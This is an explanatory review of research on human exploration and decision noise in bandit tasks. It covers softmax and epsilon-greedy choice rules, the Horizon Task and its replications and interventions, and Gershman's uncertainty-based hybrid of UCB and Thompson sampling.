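# Random exploration and decision noise in human sequential choice

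## What is the difference between exploring and choosing noisily?

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an option other than the one that looks best, in a way that can improve later choices. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence. The two conflict when someone chooses repeatedly among the same restaurants or routes to work, because finding out whether an unfamiliar option is better means giving up the familiar one at least once. Psychologists call this conflict the explore–exploit dilemma. Exploration is hard to measure because a person who passes over the best-looking option may be exploring or may have made a mistake, and the two choices look the same to an observer.

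Researchers usually study the dilemma with a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The chooser picks repeatedly among options and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, trace the task to work by Robbins in 1952. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had students choose between two machines that gave between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payoffs had a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two means differed by 4, 8, 12 or 20 points. When the means differ by only 4 points and the chooser tries each machine once, the worse one gives more points over a third of the time. An option that looks worse after a few tries may therefore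 be the better one, and the chooser can find out only by trying more.

### Two restaurants

An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a known restaurant gives a diner 60 points of enjoyment at every visit. A new restaurant gives either 40 or 70, with equal chance, and one visit reveals which. The new restaurant's expected value is 55, so a diner with only one dinner left does better at the known one.

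With n dinners left, the diner can act on what the visit reveals. The first visit to the new restaurant earns 55 on average. Half the time the restaurant turns out to be worth 70 and the diner keeps going there; otherwise the diner goes back to the 60. Each of the remaining n − 1 dinners then earns 65 on average:

Trying the new restaurant first: 55 + 65(n − 1) = 65n − 10

Staying with the known restaurant: 60n

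Trying earns more only when there are more than two dinners. Over two dinners both plans earn 120, and over six, trying earns 380 and the other plan earns 360. The horizon is the number of choices a person still has to make among the same options. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a visitor to an unfamiliar city, who can return to a newly found favourite many times during a stay of several months but gains little from finding one on the last evening.

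The diner in this calculation never acts at random. With three or more dinners left, the best plan is to try the new restaurant at once, and each dinner of delay loses 5 points. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that optimal behaviour is deterministic in bandit tasks generally, so theory predicts more visits to unfamiliar options under a long horizon but gives no direct reason for more randomness. Most real problems are much harder than the diner's. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, point out that an optimal chooser must average over all possible futures up to the horizon, which they consider impossible for any brain. People need methods that take less computation, and randomness may be one of them.

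### Two rules for noisy choice

The usual model of variable choice is the softmax rule. For options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)] / τ))

where τ, the noise scale, is a number of points. The same formula results if the chooser adds a random number to the value difference, drawn from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution of scale τ, and takes A whenever the total is above zero. The spread of that random term is the decision noise. With τ at 5, a diner who values two restaurants at 60 and 55 goes to the better one 73% of the time, and a diner who values them at 60 and 40 does so 98% of the time. A τ near zero makes the better option almost certain, and a very large τ makes the choice a coin toss.

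Many papers write the softmax rule with an inverse temperature β, equal to 1/τ. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats β as a measure of how consistent a person's decisions are. A model has fixed softmax noise, also called Boltzmann rationality, when τ stays constant and choice probability depends only on value differences. The noise then doesn't depend on how much the person knows or how many choices remain.

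Under epsilon-greedy choice, the chooser picks among all the options with equal probability on a fraction ε of occasions, and takes the one with the highest estimated value on the rest. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, call this randomness value-free. In their ice cream example, softmax noise sometimes leads a chocolate lover to pick Toblerone, a near favourite, whereas epsilon-greedy noise makes them as likely to pick spinach as Toblerone.

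If three options are worth 60, 55 and 20 points, a softmax chooser with τ at 5 picks them 73%, 27% and well under 0.1% of the time. An epsilon-greedy chooser with ε at 0.4 also picks the best one 73% of the time but splits the rest evenly, about 13% each. Only a plainly bad option can distinguish the two rules, which is why Dubois and colleagues included one in their bandit task. Participants picked it somewhat more often when they had six draws left than when they had one, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

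Knowing which choice rule fits a person's behavior doesn't tell us why they behave that way. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives two explanations for the share ε of choices that are random, motor errors and a deliberate habit of occasional exploration, and derives the same predictions from both.

The softmax rule hides a second ambiguity. Value difference and noise scale enter it only as a ratio, so doubling the noise is the same as halving the value signal:

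[V(A) − V(B)] / 2τ = ½[V(A) − V(B)] / τ

Suppose the diner used to choose the 60-point restaurant over the 55-point one 73% of the time and now does so 62% of the time. Either the noise scale has risen from 5 to 10, or the 5-point advantage now counts for only 2.5. No number of further choices between these two restaurants would show which of these changes occurred.

Wang and Wilson extend the argument to a fuller model, in which the chooser adds up a reward difference, an information bonus, a preference for the left or right side, and noise. The information bonus is the number of reward points that an option's informativeness is worth to the chooser. If a person gives reward only half its weight, doubling that person's whole sum leaves its sign, and therefore every choice, unchanged. But the doubled sum describes someone who gives reward full weight and has twice the noise, information bonus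 and side preference. A person who simply cares less about points can therefore appear to be doing more of both kinds of exploration.

The problem also occurs well outside bandit research. In *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, the researchers could not tell from their model fits whether a mouse liked sugar less or chose more randomly, and they set β to 1 for every animal. According to *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, no single task is likely to separate the two cleanly.

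### Four readings of one choice

Suppose the diner has several dinners left and chooses the new restaurant, with an expected value of 55, over the known one, with an expected value of 60. This choice has at least four explanations.

The diner may be seeking information. If knowing about the new restaurant is worth more than 5 points, going there has the higher total value, and noise isn't needed to explain the choice. Compared with never going, the knowledge is worth 5 points at each of the n − 1 later dinners, or 25 points in total when six dinners remain, counting this one. Researchers call a bias toward seeking information "directed exploration" if it grows as the information becomes more useful.

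The diner may also attach no value to information and simply vary in which restaurant they choose. A diner who compares 60 with 55 and always takes the larger number earns 360 points over six dinners and never learns whether the new restaurant is worth 70. Adding softmax noise with τ at 5 raises the average to about 368, because chance visits sometimes reveal the better restaurant early enough for the diner to return. This is still below the planner's 380, and with one dinner left the same noise lowers the average by 1.3 points. Random choice can therefore provide part of the benefit of planning with less computation, but only when there is time to use what the diner learns.

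A third possibility is error. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, distinguish noise in the senses, noise in the response and noise in the mental computation between them. A diner who turns into the wrong doorway has made a response error. Learning noise is a random error in updating an option's estimated value, so it belongs to the computation, and its effects last longer. Someone who misremembers a good meal as a poor one will avoid that restaurant on later evenings too, even though they always choose whatever seems best. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* therefore uses separate parameters for learning noise and randomness at the moment of choice.

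People often make some kind of error even when exploration has no purpose. Sanborn and colleagues report that when people are offered the same pair of fully described gambles again, they change their choice about 25% of the time if the gambles have similar expected values. When one gamble is better in every respect, two studies found inconsistent choices only 2% and 5% of the time. The total variability in someone's choices is therefore a poor measure of exploration. The usual definition of random exploration instead counts only an increase in variability when information becomes more useful, whatever process produces the increase. By this definition, the same choice can be both an error and part of random exploration, if people allow themselves more errors when errors are informative.

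Finally, the diner may have had a good reason that the analyst left out of the model. Wang and Wilson's example is a person who skips a favourite restaurant after seeing a former partner walk in. The decision is deterministic, but in a model that omits the former partner, a series of such choices will appear as noise.

Something similar happens when the analyst gets the person's beliefs wrong. Guo and Yu re-analysed the choices of 21 people in a three-deck card task from *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017). The decks' average payoffs stayed fixed within a game, but a model in which people act as if the averages drift predicted the choices better than two standard learning models did. It also gave a much larger estimate of the bonus for uncertainty and a slightly lower estimate of randomness in the choices. The sample is small,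 but all the models were fitted to the same choices, so the difference in the bonus came entirely from the assumed learning process.

Studies differ in how they label such choices. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* classes every choice of an option with less than the highest expected value as exploratory, which covers all four explanations. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues used finer categories. In games where the decks had equal average payoffs and people had seen one deck four times, one twice and one never, the first free choice went to the unseen deck 68% of the time (directed exploration) and to the seen deck with the higher average 23% of the time (exploitation). They labelled the other 9%, which went to the seen deck with the lower average, random exploration. This 9% probably understates the randomness, because a person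 choosing blindly would pick each of the other two decks just as often as this one. If the noise were epsilon-greedy, 9% on this deck would imply that about 26% of all the choices were random.

*Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* draws much the same list from clinical data, where a patient's high noise estimate may reflect a wrong model, a tendency to explore or imprecise learning. The distinction also matters to a value learner, which is a system or analyst that infers what people value from their choices. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* does this when it fits a softmax rule to estimate people's social preferences. A value learner that treats every visit to the new restaurant as a sign of liking, or as a slip, will misjudge a diner who went there to find out what it was like.

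### Why ordinary bandit data do not settle it

Even a long record of choices from an ordinary bandit task can fail to tell these explanations apart, because people's choices determine which options they learn about. People return to options that have given high rewards, so they know those options best and remain most uncertain about the options with low estimates.

A person chooses ten times between two machines whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points, picking the one that looks better eight times and the other twice. The typical error in the estimated mean is 8/√8, or 2.8 points, for the favoured machine and 8/√2, or 5.7 points, for the other. If the person picks the less-chosen machine on the eleventh choice, noise and information seeking explain the choice equally well, because that machine has both the lower estimated mean and twice the uncertainty.

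The confusion can run all the way into the fitted noise parameter. Write ΔV for one option's advantage in estimated reward and ΔU for its advantage in uncertainty, and let each unit of uncertainty be worth c points to the chooser. In the extreme case where the two advantages mirror each other exactly, so that ΔU = −kΔV, the total difference that drives choice is

ΔV + cΔU = (1 − ck)ΔV

Seeking information then only shrinks the value signal, which has the same effect on choices as adding noise. If ck is one half, a person who seeks information and has a noise scale of τ behaves exactly like one who does not and has a noise scale of 2τ. The correlation is never perfect in real data, so some difference remains, but an analyst has to detect it from the few occasions when reward and uncertainty did not follow the usual pattern. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues suggest that this may be why several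 earlier bandit studies found no directed exploration in people.

More free choices add little, because each one tends to renew the correlation between how much a person knows about an option and how rewarding it has been. An experimenter can break this correlation by dictating the first few choices. Every game of the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, begins this way.

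## How does changing the number of remaining choices reveal exploration?

A participant in the Horizon Task plays many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines. Each machine's payoffs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the experiment by Wang and Wilson. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) introduced the task, and Geana's *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015) describes the same experiment in detail. One machine in each game had a mean of 40 or 60 points, and the other's mean differed from it by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. Participants knew that one machine was always better on average and that the spread of payoffs never changed.

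In the first four plays of a game, a green square shows which of two machines the participant must play. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. Each machine appears as a column of boxes, one for each play in the game, so the participant can see from the start how many free choices will follow. Earlier payoffs stay visible in their boxes, so the participant doesn't have to remember them.

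The four instructed plays create two information conditions. In the [2 2] condition, the participant plays each machine twice and so has equal information about both. In the [1 3] condition, the participant plays one machine once and the other three times. Suppose the left machine has paid 52 in its single play, and the right machine has paid 49, 55 and 61, an average of 55. The typical error in the estimated mean is 8 points for the left machine and 8/√3, or 4.6 points, for the right. The left machine is the more informative choice because another play would reduce its error from 8 to 5.7 points, compared with a reduction from 4.6 to 4 for the right. With six free choices remaining, a participant who plays the left machine first and discovers that it is better can play it up to five more times.

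The instructed plays don't depend on what the machines pay, so the less familiar machine looks better about as often as it looks worse. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) tracked the correlation between reward and information through the game. They found that it was close to zero at the first free choice and clearly positive soon afterwards.

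For this reason, researchers usually analyse only the first free choice, the only one that short and long games share. This discards most of the data. In the original experiment, the analysis used 320 of each participant's 1,120 free choices. The later choices are hard to interpret. Zajkowski and colleagues found that the rates at which people picked the less familiar machine and the machine with the lower average both fell over the six free choices. Exploration may have faded as the horizon shrank, but participants were also learning which machine was better, and that alone could produce the same decline.

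### Shifting the choice curve and flattening it

The standard model of the first free choice is the softmax rule with an information bonus and a side preference added. Let ΔR be the right machine's observed average minus the left machine's. Let ΔI be +1 if the right machine is the more informative one, −1 if the left machine is, and 0 in the [2 2] condition. Then

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ΔR + bΔI + s] / τ))

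Here b is the information bonus, s is the preference for the right-hand side, and τ is the noise scale, all in points. Researchers estimate all three for each person at each horizon. In the original model, people judge a machine by the plain average of the payoffs they have seen from it.

A choice curve shows how often people choose the more informative machine, depending on how far its observed average is ahead of or behind the other machine's. A larger information bonus shifts the curve sideways. Someone with a bonus of 8 points is equally likely to choose either machine when the informative one is 8 points behind. A larger noise scale, τ, makes the curve flatter. Near the point where both choices are equally likely, one extra point of reward changes the choice probability by 1/(4τ), which is about 6 percentage points when τ is 4 and 3 when τ is 8.

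The following probabilities of choosing the more informative machine come from the formula, for a person with no side preference:

| Information bonus and noise scale | Informative machine 8 points behind | Averages equal | Informative machine 8 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, τ = 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| b = 8, τ = 4 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| b = 0, τ = 8 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| b = 8, τ = 8 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

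An information bonus makes people choose the informative machine more often at every reward difference. Noise makes them choose it more often when it is behind and less often when it is ahead. If an analyst saw only games in which the informative machine was 8 points behind, a rise from 12% to 27% in how often people chose it could come from either a bonus or noise. The analyst could tell the two apart by also looking at games in which that machine is ahead.

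The [2 2] games give a second way to isolate noise. Neither machine is more informative, so ΔI is zero and the information bonus has no effect. An ideal player would always choose the machine with the higher average. Many studies therefore report, alongside the fitted model, how often people choose the more informative machine in [1 3] games and how often they choose the machine with the lower average in [2 2] games. These counts are easier to understand than fitted parameters, but a side preference or a mistake in learning can affect them too.

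Suppose two games begin with the same four plays and the same payoffs, but one then allows a single free choice and the other allows six. The observed averages are identical, so softmax with a constant τ predicts the same choice probabilities for the first free choice in both games. An information bonus that grows with the horizon could explain a difference in the [1 3] games without a change in τ, but not a flatter curve in the [2 2] games, where both options offer the same amount of information.

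As with the two restaurants, a flatter curve could come from either more noise or less weight on the points. Feng and colleagues note that even response times can't separate the two, and either one counts as random exploration.

### Subtracting what people do with one choice left

Even when only one choice remains, people sometimes take the machine that looks worse by mistake. Some people also like or dislike an option merely because they know little about it. Psychologists call this an attitude to ambiguity, and it shifts the choice curve whether or not the information has any use. Both influences presumably remain when there are six choices to come, so the standard measures subtract them:

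Directed exploration = b at horizon 6 − b at horizon 1

Random exploration = τ at horizon 6 − τ at horizon 1

Suppose one person dislikes unfamiliar machines and has an information bonus of −5 points at horizon 1 and 3 points at horizon 6. Another person likes them and has bonuses of 4 and 12. Based on the long games alone, the second person seems to value information four times as much. But subtracting the horizon 1 bonus from the horizon 6 bonus gives 8 points for both people, so they show the same amount of directed exploration.

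Results can be hard to interpret without the single-choice games. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, discuss an earlier four-option gambling study in which most participants had a negative information bonus. These participants may have disliked ambiguity but still explored more than they would have with no future choices to make. The study did not measure how they would have chosen in that case. Its least familiar options also tended to pay poorly.

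*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) illustrates what the subtraction removes. In the study, 39 people played two versions of the Horizon Task, one in which every play added points and one in which every play took points away. The analysis included the 34 who performed above chance in both. People chose the less familiar machine more often when they were losing points, but they did so at both horizons, and the increase from horizon 1 to horizon 6 did not differ detectably between gains and losses (p = 0.54). An analyst who looked only at the long games might have concluded that people explore more to avoid losses.

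Krueger and colleagues attribute the preference for the less familiar machine to people's expectations before playing. If people expect milder losses than they get, they overestimate the machine they have seen only once, because their expectations influence that estimate most. Consistent with this, people favoured the less familiar machine more strongly when losses were around 60 points than when they were around 40. This preference does not depend on how useful the information is, and subtracting horizon-1 behaviour removes it.

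The subtraction depends on the baseline staying the same across horizons. If people pay less attention in long games, for example, the extra slips will be counted as random exploration. The sign of the difference is informative, but its size can greatly understate the exploratory component, because the standard deviations of independent noise sources do not add. If a person's ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and exploration contributes an independent random component with a standard deviation of 3, the total is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. Subtracting the ordinary noise gives 1 point, a third of what exploration contributed.

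### The original result and its replications

The original experiment recruited 31 Princeton students and included 30 in the main comparisons. Each played 320 games, half with one free choice and half with six. In the six-choice games, people chose the more informative machine half the time when its observed average was 8 points lower, which is one standard deviation of the payoffs. The information bonus was larger with six free choices than with one for 25 of the 30 people. Geana reports t(29) = 5.05 for this increase, so its average was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people.

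The choice curves also became flatter. Decision noise was higher at horizon 6 for 28 of the 30 people (p < 10⁻⁸), and the increase was the same in the [2 2] and [1 3] conditions. A softmax rule with fixed noise can't explain this increase. Feng and colleagues later combined data from this experiment with data from another group, keeping 46 people, and found that the noise scale typically a little more than doubled between horizon 1 and horizon 6. In the table above, doubling τ from 4 to 8 raises the chance of picking a machine that is 8 points behind from 12% to 27%.

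Geana and her co-workers simulated the choices of an ideal player, who maximises total points, and fitted the same model to them. This player's information bonus also grew with the horizon but was smaller than the students', and its choices showed no decision noise at either horizon. Geana suggests that randomness may limit the damage when people set their information bonus wrongly. The argument is plausible, since the right bonus is difficult to calculate, but the experiment doesn't test it. People with an excessive bonus would benefit from noise only when it happened to send them back to the more familiar machine.

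Later studies have replicated the basic result. Krueger and colleagues found both kinds of exploration for gains and for losses. Wang and Wilson found them again in 65 people, using repeated games to test how much of the variability is truly random. With more choices remaining, people chose the more informative machine more often (t(64) = 6.92) and the machine with the lower average more often (t(64) = 7.99). Each average increase was close to one standard deviation of the increases across people. Robert Wilson is an author of each of these studies, so they are not fully independent of the original.

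Extending the horizon beyond six choices doesn't seem to increase exploration much. Warren and colleagues gave 22 students games with 1, 6 or 11 free choices. On the first free choice, the students took the machine with the lower average 33% of the time at horizon 1, 39% at horizon 6 and 38% at horizon 11. These percentages combine directed and random exploration, but they give no sign that exploration keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices left.

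The effect of the horizon doesn't depend on the particular machines and payoffs of the original task, since other tasks give similar results. Geana had 30 people choose between two wheels of fortune with the possible payoffs written on their slices. Question marks covered four slices of one wheel, and people saw a covered number only when the wheel stopped on it. They chose the partly hidden wheel 38% of the time when they had one spin, and on 56% of first spins when they had five. In another bandit task, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that people with a longer horizon chose the high-value option less often, and chose the low-value option and options they knew less about more often.

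### Changing one kind of exploration without the other

Both measures increase with the horizon, so a single process might produce both. People who show more directed exploration also tend to show more random exploration. Zajkowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 in 277 people, which is reliably above zero, but differences in one measure account for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The two kinds of exploration could share a general drive to explore and still depend on different brain systems. Experimenters can test this by trying to change one without changing the other.

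Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Earlier imaging studies had linked this area to exploration, but some had defined exploration as choosing uncertain options and others as choosing low-value options. They delivered 600 pulses over 40 seconds, which can make the cortex beneath the coil less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Each participant also received the same stimulation at the top of the head as a control, with at least five days between sessions. After each stimulation, participants played 160 games, which took 43 minutes on average. Twenty-five people provided complete data.

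Frontopolar stimulation made people less likely to choose the more informative machine when six choices remained, but not when one remained. The interaction between stimulation and horizon was statistically significant (p = 0.036). In the fitted model, the information bonus at horizon 6 fell by about 4.8 points. Stimulation had no reliable effect on how often people chose the lower-average machine in [2 2] games or on decision noise in any condition.

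This supports a separate system for directed exploration, though not very strongly. After subtracting the horizon-1 bonus, the researchers estimated that directed exploration fell by 3.1 points, with a 94% probability that there was any reduction. They had also planned for 16 participants but enlarged the group to 31 after comments from reviewers, which makes a p-value just under 0.05 less convincing. The lack of a significant effect on noise doesn't show that noise was unaffected, because 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate change.

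The effect's location in the brain is also uncertain. Magnetic stimulation spreads to neighbouring areas, some of which also contribute to decisions about exploration, and it can change activity in distant areas connected to the target. This version of the task also removed earlier payoffs from the screen, so participants had to remember them. Worse memory would not obviously reduce information seeking only in the long games, but removing the payoffs makes the experiment harder to compare with the original.

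Warren and colleagues tried to change random exploration with atomoxetine, a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Atomoxetine raises levels of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that makes neurons throughout the brain more responsive. According to an influential theory, a high steady level of norepinephrine makes behaviour more variable and helps an animal abandon what it is doing and explore. They therefore expected the drug to increase random exploration and leave directed exploration unchanged.

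The 22 participants took 40 milligrams of atomoxetine in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart and in random order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill they had taken. They began the task about three hours later. The drug had no detectable effect on the information bonus, but it reduced the growth of decision noise with the horizon (p < 0.01), the opposite of the prediction. The group estimates of the noise scale, in points, were:

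| Condition | 1 choice left | 6 choices left | 11 choices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2 2], placebo | 4.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| [2 2], atomoxetine | 4.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| [1 3], placebo | 5.2 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| [1 3], atomoxetine | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.7 |

In the [2 2] games, the drug reduced the increase in noise only at horizon 11. From horizon 1 to horizon 6, noise rose slightly more under the drug than under the placebo. In the [1 3] games, the drug reduced the increase at horizon 6 from 4.6 points to 1.4. About a third of that reduction came from higher noise at horizon 1, when only one choice is left and there is nothing to gain from exploring. A change in baseline noise can therefore look like a change in random exploration, and we can't tell from the subtraction alone which one the drug affected.

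Warren and colleagues offer several explanations for the unexpected direction. Norepinephrine may reduce decision noise. The participants had already completed two other experiments that day, one of them in a brain scanner, so they may have been tired, and the drug may have restored their concentration. Atomoxetine may also have strengthened brief bursts of norepinephrine, which are thought to help people focus on a task, and it raises dopamine in the front of the brain. The study provides some evidence that decision noise can change without a change in the information bonus, but little support for the theory that motivated it.

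Stimulation changed only the information bonus, while the drug changed only the noise. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a similar separation, using differences in how heavily people discount delayed rewards. These results would be unlikely if directed and random exploration reflected a single process. But both intervention studies were small, and their case for separate systems rests partly on null results.

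### A longer horizon also makes the problem harder

A participant with one choice left only has to compare two averages, but with six choices left there are 64 possible sequences of machines, and each play can have many different payoffs. People usually make more mistakes on harder problems, so the additional variability in long games might be error rather than exploration. Subtracting horizon-1 behaviour doesn't rule this out, because it removes only the errors people make at both horizons.

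The [2 2] games weaken the objection somewhat. In these games, the best first choice is the machine with the higher average, however many choices follow, so a participant who sees this doesn't need to plan. Noise still rose as much as in the [1 3] games. But participants may not notice how simple the problem is, and someone who tries to think through six choices in every long game could make mistakes in both conditions.

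In a control version of the wheels-of-fortune task, Geana left every slice of both wheels uncovered, so there was nothing to learn. The choice curves for short and long games overlapped, so people evidently don't become careless just because more choices lie ahead or because each choice makes up a smaller share of the total. But uncovering the slices removed both the reason to explore and the difficulty of planning, so the control can't show which of them produces the extra noise in long games when some slices are hidden.

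The additional variability may also be both error and exploration. Geana discusses the possibility that people stop calculating the value of exploring when the calculation takes more effort than it is worth, and explore partly at random instead. The difficulty of the problem would then make their choices both less accurate and more exploratory. It would still be unclear whether people raise their variability because it is useful or because they can't prevent it. To find out, an experimenter would have to make choices harder without making information more useful, or look for signs of the underlying process in something other than the choices.

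## Do people choose more randomly when they are more uncertain?

Decision noise could increase for many reasons. One proposal is that people keep track of how uncertain they are about each option and choose more randomly when they are more uncertain. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard University, developed the best-known version, which has one part for a bias towards the less certain option and another for variability in choice. Both parts depend on an estimate of the person's uncertainty after each payoff.

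### Tracking a mean and an uncertainty

A Bayesian learner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them after every observation. In Gershman's tasks, both the payoffs and the learner's beliefs about each machine's average payoff follow bell-shaped curves. A mean m and a standard deviation σ therefore describe each belief completely. The mean is the learner's best estimate of the average payoff, and the standard deviation is the typical size of the error in that estimate.

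The Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track a quantity through noisy measurements, updates both numbers. If a machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of s and it has just paid r, the learner makes three calculations:

k = σ² / (σ² + s²)

new m = m + k(r − m)

new σ² = (1 − k)σ²

The learning rate k is the share of the surprise, r − m, that the learner adds to the old estimate. It is close to 1 when the learner knows little and the payoffs are reliable, and close to 0 when the learner knows a lot or the payoffs are very noisy.

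Suppose a learner's initial estimate of a machine's average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, and the machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 4. The first learning rate is 100/116, or 0.86. If the machine pays 10, the estimate rises to 8.6 and σ falls to 3.7. The second learning rate is only 0.46, so a payoff of 4 lowers the estimate to 6.5, and σ falls to 2.7. Any two payoffs would have reduced σ by the same amount, because its calculation doesn't use their values. For a machine the learner hasn't tried, σ stays at 10.

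### Two ways to use uncertainty

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, gives each option a bonus in proportion to its uncertainty and picks the highest total:

choose the option with the largest m + cσ

The name refers to m + cσ, which is near the top of the range of plausible values. Here c is an information bonus per point of uncertainty. If c is 1, an option with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 12 and beats an option with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, which scores 10.

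UCB contains no randomness, so researchers who apply it to people add a normally distributed error to the comparison. Let ΔV be option 1's advantage in estimated mean, m₁ − m₂, and let ΔU be its relative uncertainty, σ₁ − σ₂. If the error has a standard deviation of λ, then

P(1) = Φ([ΔV + cΔU] / λ)

where Φ(x) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. This curve has almost the same shape as the softmax curve.

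Thompson sampling uses uncertainty differently. The chooser draws one possible value for each option from their beliefs and takes the option with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is ΔV, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its standard deviation is the total uncertainty:

T = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The chooser takes option 1 whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

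P(1) = Φ(ΔV / T)

Suppose option 1 is ahead by 2 points. If both standard deviations are 2, T is 2.83 and a chooser using Thompson sampling picks option 1 with probability 0.76. If both are 6, T is 8.49 and the probability drops to 0.59. A softmax rule with fixed noise would give the same probability in both cases. Thompson sampling also becomes more consistent as the chooser learns, because every play reduces T.

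When the means are equal, ΔV is zero and Thompson sampling picks each option half the time. This holds even if one option has a standard deviation of 6 and the other has 0, because half of the draws for the uncertain option fall above the known value. UCB would favour the uncertain option. With two options, relative uncertainty shifts the choice curve under UCB, and total uncertainty flattens it under Thompson sampling.

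*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this separation no longer holds with three or more options. Suppose three options have equal means and standard deviations of 6, 2 and 2. Thompson sampling picks the most uncertain one 43% of the time, because its draws are the most likely to be very high. That option remains the most frequent choice, at about 37%, even if its mean is 1 point below the others. An experimenter who used three options could therefore mistake Thompson sampling for a preference for information.

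Gershman's hybrid model combines the two rules:

P(1) = Φ(w₁ΔV + w₂ΔU + w₃ΔV/T)

The weight w₁ measures sensitivity to value with constant noise, w₂ measures attraction to the less certain option, and w₃ measures the part of value sensitivity that weakens as total uncertainty grows. If w₂ and w₃ are zero, the rule has fixed noise. If w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is 1, the rule is exactly Thompson sampling.

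### Gershman's experiments and the safe and risky machines

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, used two bandit tasks. In one, people chose between a machine with variable payoffs and a machine that always paid the same amount. In the other, both machines' payoffs varied. According to Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, 44 people played 20 games of ten choices each in the second task. Gershman found that people mixed the two strategies, and the hybrid fitted their choices better than the simpler rules did.

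In that task, total uncertainty falls with every choice, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that makes people more consistent as a game goes on. Gershman therefore designed another task in which labels on the machines set the uncertainty. A "safe" machine, marked S, pays the same amount every time, so one play reveals its value. A "risky" machine, marked R, has variable payoffs. People know what the labels mean and that risky machines pay no more or less on average than safe ones.

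In RS games the first machine is risky and the second is safe, and in SR games the order is reversed. Switching from RS to SR reverses the relative uncertainty without changing the total, and UCB predicts that this shifts the choice curve. In RR and SS games the two machines are alike, but total uncertainty is higher in RR, so Thompson sampling predicts a flatter choice curve for RR than for SS.

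Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, gave the task to 121 people online and analysed the 116 who chose the better machine at least 55% of the time. Each person played 30 games of ten choices. The machines' average payoffs came from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and each risky machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of 4, as in the Kalman filter example.

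The results matched both predictions. Relative uncertainty shifted the curve towards the risky machine (F = 40.46, p < 0.001) with no significant effect on its slope (p = 0.08). Total uncertainty made the curve flatter (F = 71.65, p < 0.001) without significantly shifting it (p = 0.25). The researchers also compared four models using the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better:

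| Terms in the model | BIC |
|---|---|
| ΔV/T | 17,262 |
| ΔV | 13,493 |
| ΔV and ΔU | 12,874 |
| ΔV, ΔU and ΔV/T | 12,689 |

The hybrid model fits best. Adding relative uncertainty to the fixed-noise model lowers the BIC by 619, and then adding total uncertainty lowers it by another 185. A model with only the Thompson term fits far worse than the fixed-noise model.

Part of the reason is the way the model treats safe machines. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras gave safe payoffs a variance of 0.00001, because exactly zero causes numerical problems. Once someone has tried both machines in an SS game, T is about 0.0045, and a 1-point difference in value makes ΔV/T about 224. Exact Thompson sampling would then never choose the worse machine, but people occasionally do. The model can fit these choices only if w₃ is tiny, and if it has no other term, a w₃ that small makes its predicted choices between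 risky machines nearly random.

The same issue affects the size of the coefficients in a brain-imaging study, *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020). Tomov, Truong and colleagues scanned 31 people during the safe-versus-risky task and estimated w₁ at 0.166, w₂ at 0.175 and w₃ at 0.005, all reliably above zero. Because w₁ and w₂ are nearly equal, each point of relative uncertainty was worth about one point of reward. A machine whose value has a standard deviation of 3.7 therefore gets a bonus of about 4 points over one whose value is known exactly.

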